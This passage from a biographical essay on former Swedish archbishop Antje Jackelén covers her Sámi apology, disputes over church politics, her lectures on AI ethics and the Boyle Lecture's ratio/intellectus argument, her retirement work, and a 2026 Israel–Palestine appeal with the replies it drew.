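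On 24 November 2021, in Uppsala Cathedral, Jackelén apologised on behalf of the church to the Sámi, the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia. The church had helped suppress their religion, had been involved in separate and inferior schools for Sámi children, and had assisted researchers in "racial biology". She repeated the apology in Luleå, northern Sweden, in October 2022.

### The charge that the church had become political

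In 2013, Hamberg complained, among other things, that the church had become too politicised. Jackelén gave such critics another example in a radio interview in January 2014, when she said that parts of the programme of the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party, did "not rhyme well with a Christian outlook". Nordstjernan's *Archbishop concerned about SD politics* reports that the party's results in recent church elections and aggressive messages from its supporters worried her.

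Barrling argues that the Church of Sweden turned to the left after 1968, became easier for politicians to control and lost some of its spiritual life. In her account, people replaced God as the church's foundation, and democratic votes replaced God's will. Her criticism covers several decades of the church's history, and Jackelén is only one example.

In her 2025 review, Jackelén replies that Barrling confuses taking responsibility for society with party politics, which is about exercising power. She also disputes the history, pointing to 1968, when the World Council of Churches met in Uppsala and discussed racism, war and colonialism. Martin Luther King was due to preach at the opening service but had been murdered three months earlier. A Swedish priest, Martin Lönnebo, responded by having a large candle holder made for the cathedral. Similar ones now stand in almost every Swedish church,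 and lighting a candle has become one of the most common ways of praying in Sweden. Jackelén sees this as evidence that prayer and political concern grew together. She adds that churches in many countries hear the same accusation, especially where populism is growing.

The candle holders are good evidence against the idea that political engagement always drives out spirituality. Jackelén's distinction between social responsibility and party politics is harder to apply to her own remarks in 2014, when she criticised the Sweden Democrats by name. In her defence, the party was also standing in church elections, so its programme was the church's business. Because political parties compete for seats in the church's governing bodies, an archbishop can't easily stay out of politics. Jackelén (2017) seemed aware of this problem when she told a newly elected General Synod that its members had won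 their seats through their nominating groups, but that the real reason they sat there was their baptism.

### Komet and the 2020 lecture

As a bishop, Jackelén continued her work on theology and science, and from 2008 to 2014 she was president of the European Society for the Study of Science and Theology. In 2018 the Swedish government set up Komet, the Committee for Technological Innovation and Ethics, to identify policy problems raised by new technologies, reduce uncertainty about existing rules and help the government develop policy faster. Jackelén was a member from 18 December 2018 to 14 September 2020.

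Three months after leaving the committee, she gave an online lecture for her former seminary in Chicago and an associated research centre. The published version, Jackelén (2021), in *Technology, Theology, and Spirituality in the Digital Age*, does not mention Komet, so it does not show what she argued on the committee. In 2002 she had written about implants and machines that might replace human beings. In the lecture she was more concerned with social media, personal data and democracy, but she again asked who benefits and who loses.

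She begins with what she calls the five Ps: polarization, populism, protectionism, post-truth and patriarchy. She thinks they reinforce one another. Widening gaps in income, education and health divide a society, which gives populists an opportunity. Populists claim to speak for a people with a single voice and place their own nation above others. This leads to protectionism, by which she means putting one's own group first at the expense of common interests. Protectionist campaigns often rely on lies, and when liars win elections without shame, voters and politicians lose the shared standards that democracy needs. She admits that patriarchy is much older than the other four, but she thinks it strengthens them and gains strength from them.

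Jackelén asserts most of these links without testing them. A country can be polarised without becoming protectionist. The list works better as a description of attitudes that often occur together, such as hostility to migrants, climate policy and gender equality. She adds that AI could make the combination worse, and mentions attempts to manipulate elections and Facebook's role in the genocide against the Rohingya in Myanmar.

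She counters the five Ps with the *fourfold web of relationality*. Human beings depend on the rest of nature, need other people to survive, need a healthy relation to themselves, and have always looked for a relation to something transcendent, which many call God. She judges a new technology by asking whether it helps or harms each of these four relations.

Her main example is social media. She doubts that evolution has prepared anyone to find out what thousands of people think of them, as they do when they count "likes". She also borrows the philosopher Byung-Chul Han's argument that oppressed people tend to resist, but people who freely hand over their data and attention have nobody to resist, so they turn their aggression on themselves. Finally, she asks whether a society that wants everything to be transparent can leave room for the transcendent, which nobody can fully know.

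Her evidence on social media is uneven. She cites a survey finding that the number of American teenagers who had recently experienced depression rose 59 percent between 2007 and 2017, and 66 percent among girls. She says only that the increase in mental health disorders coincided with the spread of mobile phones, which does not show that phones caused it. Several of her other points come from *The Social Dilemma*, a one-sided Netflix documentary.

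Jackelén wants ethics to be part of AI development from the first design and throughout an algorithm's life. She objects to the usual practice of calling in an ethicist once something has gone wrong. Justin Rosenstein, an engineer who helped to create Facebook's "like" button, said his team had wanted to spread "positivity and love" and had never thought of depressed teenagers or political polarization. His account supports her point, but an ethicist on the team might not have foreseen the harm either. Her demand for ethics throughout a system's life is therefore more important than her demand for it at the start.

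She also recognises that people disagree about ethics. In the Moral Machine experiment at MIT, researchers asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident, and the answers differed between cultures. Jackelén asks who should decide which ethics to build in. She recommends more varied teams and points to the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, but neither determines which answer a developer should choose.

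She argues that AI should be "human-centric" and deliberately avoids the word "anthropocentric". By anthropocentrism she means the attitude that has led people to exploit nature and so helped to cause the climate crisis. Human-centric development starts from human dignity and rights, but it also aims to make all four relations flourish, including the relation to nature. The distinction depends on her definition, because most people would not expect "human-centric" to include nature or God. She also does not say what should happen when the relations conflict, for instance when a data centre that runs a useful medical system takes water from a river.

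She gives the church four roles. Its prophetic role is to notice the people who do not benefit from the technology and speak up for them. Its diaconal role, from the Greek word for service, is to listen and give practical help. Its ethical role is to start conversations and join those that others have begun. Its theological role is to raise questions that people rarely ask and offer a basis for spiritual life. As an example she cites Steven Croft, the Anglican Bishop of Oxford, who had drawn up ten commandments for AI. One was that nobody should develop or use AI without considering the ethical consequences.

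### Retirement

On 7 December 2021 the Church of Sweden announced that Jackelén would retire the following autumn. In June 2022 the church elected Martin Modéus, the Bishop of Linköping, to succeed her. He won 59 percent of the vote against 41 percent for Johan Dalman, who had received nine votes in 2013, according to the Church of Sweden. Jackelén laid down her bishop's staff in Uppsala Cathedral on 30 October 2022. Modéus took office there as the 71st archbishop on 4 December, the date CNE.news' *Martin Modéus new archbishop of the Church of Sweden* (2022) had given after his election.

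## Work since retirement: Lund, the Boyle Lecture and public debate

### Posts since 2022

Jackelén returned to Lund University in 2023 as a senior adviser in systematic theology. On her Lund University staff page, *Antje Jackelén*, she says her main field is the relationship between science and theology and that she is now also curious about digitalisation. The university still listed her there in August 2026.

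In 2023 she also joined the World Council of Churches' Commission on Faith and Order, where theologians from many traditions, including the Catholic Church, work on questions that still divide Christians. The Elijah Interfaith Institute's online biography of her still described her as a member in September 2026. From 2022 to 2025 she sat on the Anglican Communion Science Commission, which helps Anglican churches engage with science.

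Her CV at Lund University shows that in 2023 she left the council of the Lutheran World Federation after thirteen years, the last six as vice-president for the Nordic region, and stepped down as a co-president of Religions for Peace. She was still advising *Zygon* and KAICIID, an international centre for dialogue between religions, when she last updated the CV in February 2025.

### Books, chapters and spiritual sustainability

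In 2024 Jackelén published *Tio tankar för själens hunger* ("Ten thoughts for the hunger of the soul"), in which she returns to the fourfold web of relationality from her 2020 lecture. The same year she wrote a chapter on AI and communication about eternal questions for a Swedish collection edited by Amanda Lagerkvist. Its title begins with the question "Is the conversation possible?" She later cited the chapter for the view that AI leads people back to basic questions, such as what reason is.

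Her other main text from 2024 was an essay on *spiritual sustainability*, written with Anders Wejryd, her predecessor as archbishop, for a Church of Sweden study of forestry. Most definitions of sustainability have an ecological, an economic and a social part, and Jackelén wants to add a spiritual one. She defines spirituality as the habit of cultivating one's spiritual or existential gifts and needs, whether or not one belongs to a religion. A spiritually sustainable society would be one in which people can keep doing this. For a forest owner, spiritual sustainability could involve asking what a wood means to the people who walk there, as well as what the timber is worth and which species live in it.

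The municipality of Ljusdal has already adopted the idea. Its policy for the tourist resort of Järvsö lists existential or spiritual sustainability alongside the ecological, social, economic and cultural kinds.

Jackelén supports the proposal by pointing out that the World Council of Churches was discussing sustainability in the 1970s, before the United Nations' Brundtland report made the word famous in 1987, and that more than 80 percent of the world's people have a religious affiliation. Neither fact shows that attention to spirituality makes development more sustainable, but she cites research that suggests it can. A policy would also need a way to tell whether spiritual sustainability was rising or falling. Petersen (2025), in *Sustainable Development and the Spiritual*, supports her proposal and raises this problem. He suggests that governments compare scenarios for the future using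 a broad idea of quality of life, which might draw attention to the spiritual side. That would help governments discuss it but would not give them a way to measure it.

### The Boyle Lecture

Jackelén gave the Boyle Lecture on 17 February 2025 at the church of St Mary-le-Bow in London. Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist, left money for lectures in defence of Christianity, and the modern series named after him deals with science and religion. Jackelén (2025) argues in *Boyle Lecture 2025—Science, Technology, Theology, and Spirituality* that the four fields in the title need to work together.

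She begins with C. P. Snow, who complained in 1959 that scientists and scholars in the humanities could not talk to each other. Snow mostly blamed educated people who ignored science. Jackelén has more often met scientists who ignore the humanities. She recalls one who had never heard of hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, and concluded that it couldn't be important.

She also gives a short and rather funny history of her field. In the 1980s, physicists tried to teach theologians quantum theory. Then molecular biologists said that religion was all in the genes, and after them cognitive scientists found religion natural, "sort of". Last, climate scientists said they needed religion because people would not change their way of life quickly enough without it.

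#### The fourth insult

In 1917 Sigmund Freud described three narcissistic insults, discoveries that had wounded human self-love. Copernicus showed that people do not live at the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that they are not the crown of creation. Freud credited himself with showing that people are not masters of their own minds. Jackelén thinks AI adds a fourth insult, to the human intellect.

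The philosopher Donna Haraway had already proposed a different fourth wound, the merging of human bodies with information technology. Jackelén does not think it qualifies, because people mostly see implants, which she had discussed in her essay on techno sapiens, as a remedy or an improvement, and so experience a gain. With AI, the loss can be more prominent. She acknowledges that many people welcome AI as an assistant, so the contrast is one of degree.

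She then considers three ways of coping with the insult. Erik Renström, the vice-chancellor of Lund University, would change the name to "co-intelligence", meaning a resource that complements people's own minds. Jackelén thinks this might soften the threat but would not remove it.

Other scholars question whether AI is intelligent at all. The Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors considers it rather stupid compared with humans and promises readers that they will not become its pets. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability without reference to meaning.

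Fraser Watts, who works on psychology and theology, prefers to speak of several intelligences, such as artistic, personal and moral ones. He connects them with a way of knowing that depends on having a body, feelings and a social life.

Jackelén finds some truth in all of these answers, but she thinks they miss the point. AI was never built to develop and work like human intelligence, so showing that it works differently settles little. As AI systems process more data faster, she expects people to judge them by their output and care less about how they produce it.

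Jackelén gives the example of a person with a massive fear of death whose partner can't help, being afraid too, but who gets caring and valuable advice from an AI assistant. She asks how much it would then matter what anyone calls the assistant, or whether it is really intelligent. She thinks people cross one line when they can no longer judge whether an AI's answers on important public questions are useful or even plausible, and another when they stop minding that it only pretends to feel.

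#### Ratio and intellectus

Her own answer comes from Nicholas of Cusa, a fifteenth-century philosopher and cardinal, who used two Latin words for reason. *Ratio* is the reason people use to calculate, control and monitor, which they need for everyday life and for experiments. *Intellectus* is the reason they use to understand, by looking and listening. It allows them to relate to what nobody can ever fully know, without trying to turn it into knowledge. Cusa called this attitude "learned ignorance", a phrase he used as the title of a book in 1440.

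Jackelén holds that *ratio* is not fully rational without *intellectus*, and that modern societies have neglected *intellectus* because *ratio* appeals to their wish for control. In her view, AI is increasingly impressive at *ratio* but lacks *intellectus*. She sums this up in a quip, "AI hallucinates, human intelligence transcends", which is a little unfair, since humans also see patterns that aren't there.

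This answer has a problem because, like Watts's, it distinguishes between kinds of intelligence. If people who get good advice don't care how a system produced it, they won't care whether it had *intellectus* either. Her example also weakens her answer, because she considers *intellectus* indispensable for questions like the fear of death, yet in her story the AI handles that question better than a human being.

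The example assumes that the advice is good. She could reply that advice given without *intellectus* will sooner or later prove shallow, but that is a prediction about how good AI can become.

A better defence is that some of what matters is not output. The frightened person still has to come to terms with dying, and neither the assistant nor the partner can do that for them. When Jackelén says that output counts, she is mostly predicting how people will behave, and she thinks this prospect is dangerous. People can then use her distinction to see which part of their own reason to keep using, whatever machines can do.

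This works, but it also supports two of the three answers she rejected. Gärdenfors worries less about clever machines than about people who voluntarily stop thinking for themselves. The intuitive, embodied intelligence that Watts considers especially important for spirituality is very close to *intellectus*. Only the proposal to rename AI still offers no help to a person who is afraid of death.

In February 2025, Jackelén also said that because today's AI lacks *intellectus*, people can call it "quite stupid" after all. That July, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full written proofs, and AI has since helped mathematicians solve open research problems. She could still classify a proof as *ratio*, but mathematicians generally think that finding one takes insight, so her two kinds of reason are harder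 to tell apart than they were when she spoke.

#### Petersen's response

Arthur Petersen, a professor of science, technology and public policy at University College London, responded the same evening. He praised her defence of the humanities but doubted that theology could play the part she gave it, because a secular university like his own could not draw on theology as a church can. He also thought spirituality had become largely private, and that critical theologians no longer seemed able to mobilise a public or influence scientists deeply. He recommended philosophy as the go-between, in particular metamodernism, whose followers try to move between premodern, modern and postmodern worldviews without getting lost in any of them.

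Jackelén had allowed for differences of context, so Petersen does not contradict her outright. His objection is strongest where she wants engineers and governments to listen, and weaker in a country like Sweden, where more than half the population belongs to a church. Metamodernism is also much less widely known than theology, and it is hard to see why it would reach a larger audience.

Petersen agrees that modern societies have preferred *ratio*, but argues that scientists have always used *intellectus* too, because they constantly make judgments knowing they may be wrong. This changes the word's meaning, since Jackelén's *intellectus* relates to what nobody can know, while Petersen's includes handling ordinary uncertainty, some of which a computer can calculate. His reading makes the idea more useful to scientists but less useful for distinguishing people from machines. He mentions AI only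 in passing and does not discuss the fourth insult.

Petersen's best example is a meeting in Yokohama in 2014, where a national delegation asked authors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to mention Mother Earth in a summary for policymakers. He was there and says the authors reacted like deer in headlights. They described indigenous knowledge as a resource for adapting to climate change and left Mother Earth out. Petersen admits he does not know what they should have written, but he wants scientists to learn to treat spiritual ideas as more than a tool.

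The International Society for Science and Religion put the lecture online on 19 March 2025 and followed it with a live discussion. One of the two panellists was Noreen Herzfeld, whose article on AI and the image of God had appeared beside Jackelén's in 2002.

### Hope and optimism

Jackelén ends the lecture with hope, which she distinguishes from optimism. She says optimists and pessimists both extend what they already know into the future, with optimists picking out the trends that look good. Hope is "the practice of spotting the promise", and people who hope want to change reality instead of prolonging it. This is her earlier distinction between *futurum* and *adventus* in everyday language.

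She compares hope to a muscle, which people are born with but have to exercise. Hopeful people face reasons for despair and leave room for anger and grief. They take account of both human weakness and ingenuity, and remember that in most situations they can still choose to act with courage.

If emissions keep rising, an optimist who expected them to fall has lost the reason for optimism, but someone with hope can go on working. Because hope does not depend on the trend, it is also difficult to correct. Jackelén concedes that hope can deceive people, and she wants it to draw on the best available knowledge, but she does not explain how to tell a promise from a wish. In her earlier work the promise came from God, but in London she did not say who makes it. Without an answer, a listener who does not believe in God has less reason to trust it.

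### Public debate

Jackelén has continued to write for newspapers and church periodicals. In January 2025 she wrote in *Dagens Nyheter* that Jesus, not a bishop's words, was provocative (Jackelén, 2025, *Det är inte biskopens ord som är provocerande, utan Jesus*). The bishop was presumably Mariann Budde of Washington, who had just asked President Trump in a sermon to show mercy.

In her review of Katarina Barrling's book later that year, Jackelén objected further to the charge that the church had become political. Barrling assumes that the total amount of religious thinking in a society stays constant, so politics must gain whatever religion loses. Jackelén points out that this assumption is both the book's starting point and its conclusion. Anyone who accepts this assumption has ruled out in advance that a church could become both more prayerful and more politically engaged.

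She seems to have published nothing new on AI in 2026. *Tills rättvisa och fred omfamnar varandra* ("Until justice and peace embrace each other") (Jackelén, 2026) is a four-page article for a church periodical, and its title echoes Psalm 85.

On 7 November 2026, *Dagens Nyheter* published online an appeal on Israel and Palestine signed by Jackelén, fellow former archbishops Wejryd and KG Hammar, and 67 other Christians. According to *Kristna toppar dömer ut svensk Israelpolitik* (Ekelund 2026), the main demands are that the Swedish government support a Palestinian state within the 1967 borders, work to get humanitarian aid through, and cut off all Swedish support that contributes to unlawful occupation.

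The signatories also called for sanctions and a boycott of illegal Israeli settlements, according to *Peter Halldorf krever sanksjoner og boikott av Israel* (Jahr, 2026). Most of them belonged to the Church of Sweden or to Equmeniakyrkan, a Swedish free church. *70 kristna profiler* (Zetterman, 2026) adds that they asked Swedish Christians to "reformulate" their description of reality. With 70 names on the appeal, it is not clear how much of it Jackelén wrote.

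The Christian newspaper *Dagen* printed most of the replies. Helmerson (2026), in *Kyrkans kvinnor och män låter som enögda aktivister om Israel*, agreed that much of Israel's conduct deserved the sharpest criticism but found the appeal strikingly one-sided. He noted that the signatories condemned the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 twice but otherwise criticised only Israel. He also complained that they wrote as if nothing had happened in the Middle East since about 1982, although an opposition leader, Gabi Eisenkot, had just been asked to form an Israeli government. That happened on 8 November, a day after the appeal went online, so the signatories could hardly have discussed it.

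Lars Adaktusson, a former member of parliament for the Christian Democrats, made a similar complaint in *De 70 kyrkliga debattörerna talar om ett men tiger om annat* (2026). He found it remarkable that the signatories demanded nothing of Hamas, which he held responsible for the war. Part of the imbalance arises because they were writing about Swedish policy, and Sweden has trade and military cooperation with Israel that it could restrict, but nothing comparable with Hamas. His criticism has more force against their request that Swedish Christians describe the conflict differently, which this explanation does not cover.

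On 24 November the three former archbishops and 21 others replied in Dagen with *Lars Adaktusson duckar för våra frågor om Sveriges Israelpolitik* (2026). They said Adaktusson had accused them of wanting to ban financial support but had left out the decisive words "to illegal settlements". They asked again how Sweden would make sure that its economic and political ties did not contribute to the occupation.

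The exchange was still going on in December. In *Adaktusson, räknas inte de palestinska kristna?*, Anna Ardin (2026), one of the 70, objected that Adaktusson was setting the suffering of Christians in Muslim countries against that of Palestinians under occupation. A columnist had made much the same comparison when she criticised Jackelén's Christmas greeting in 2012. Ardin cited Taybeh, a Christian village on the West Bank, where she wrote that Israeli settlers had set fire to cars and land and stopped people from harvesting their olives. The village's Catholic priest said the violence had driven more than 70 people away in three years.
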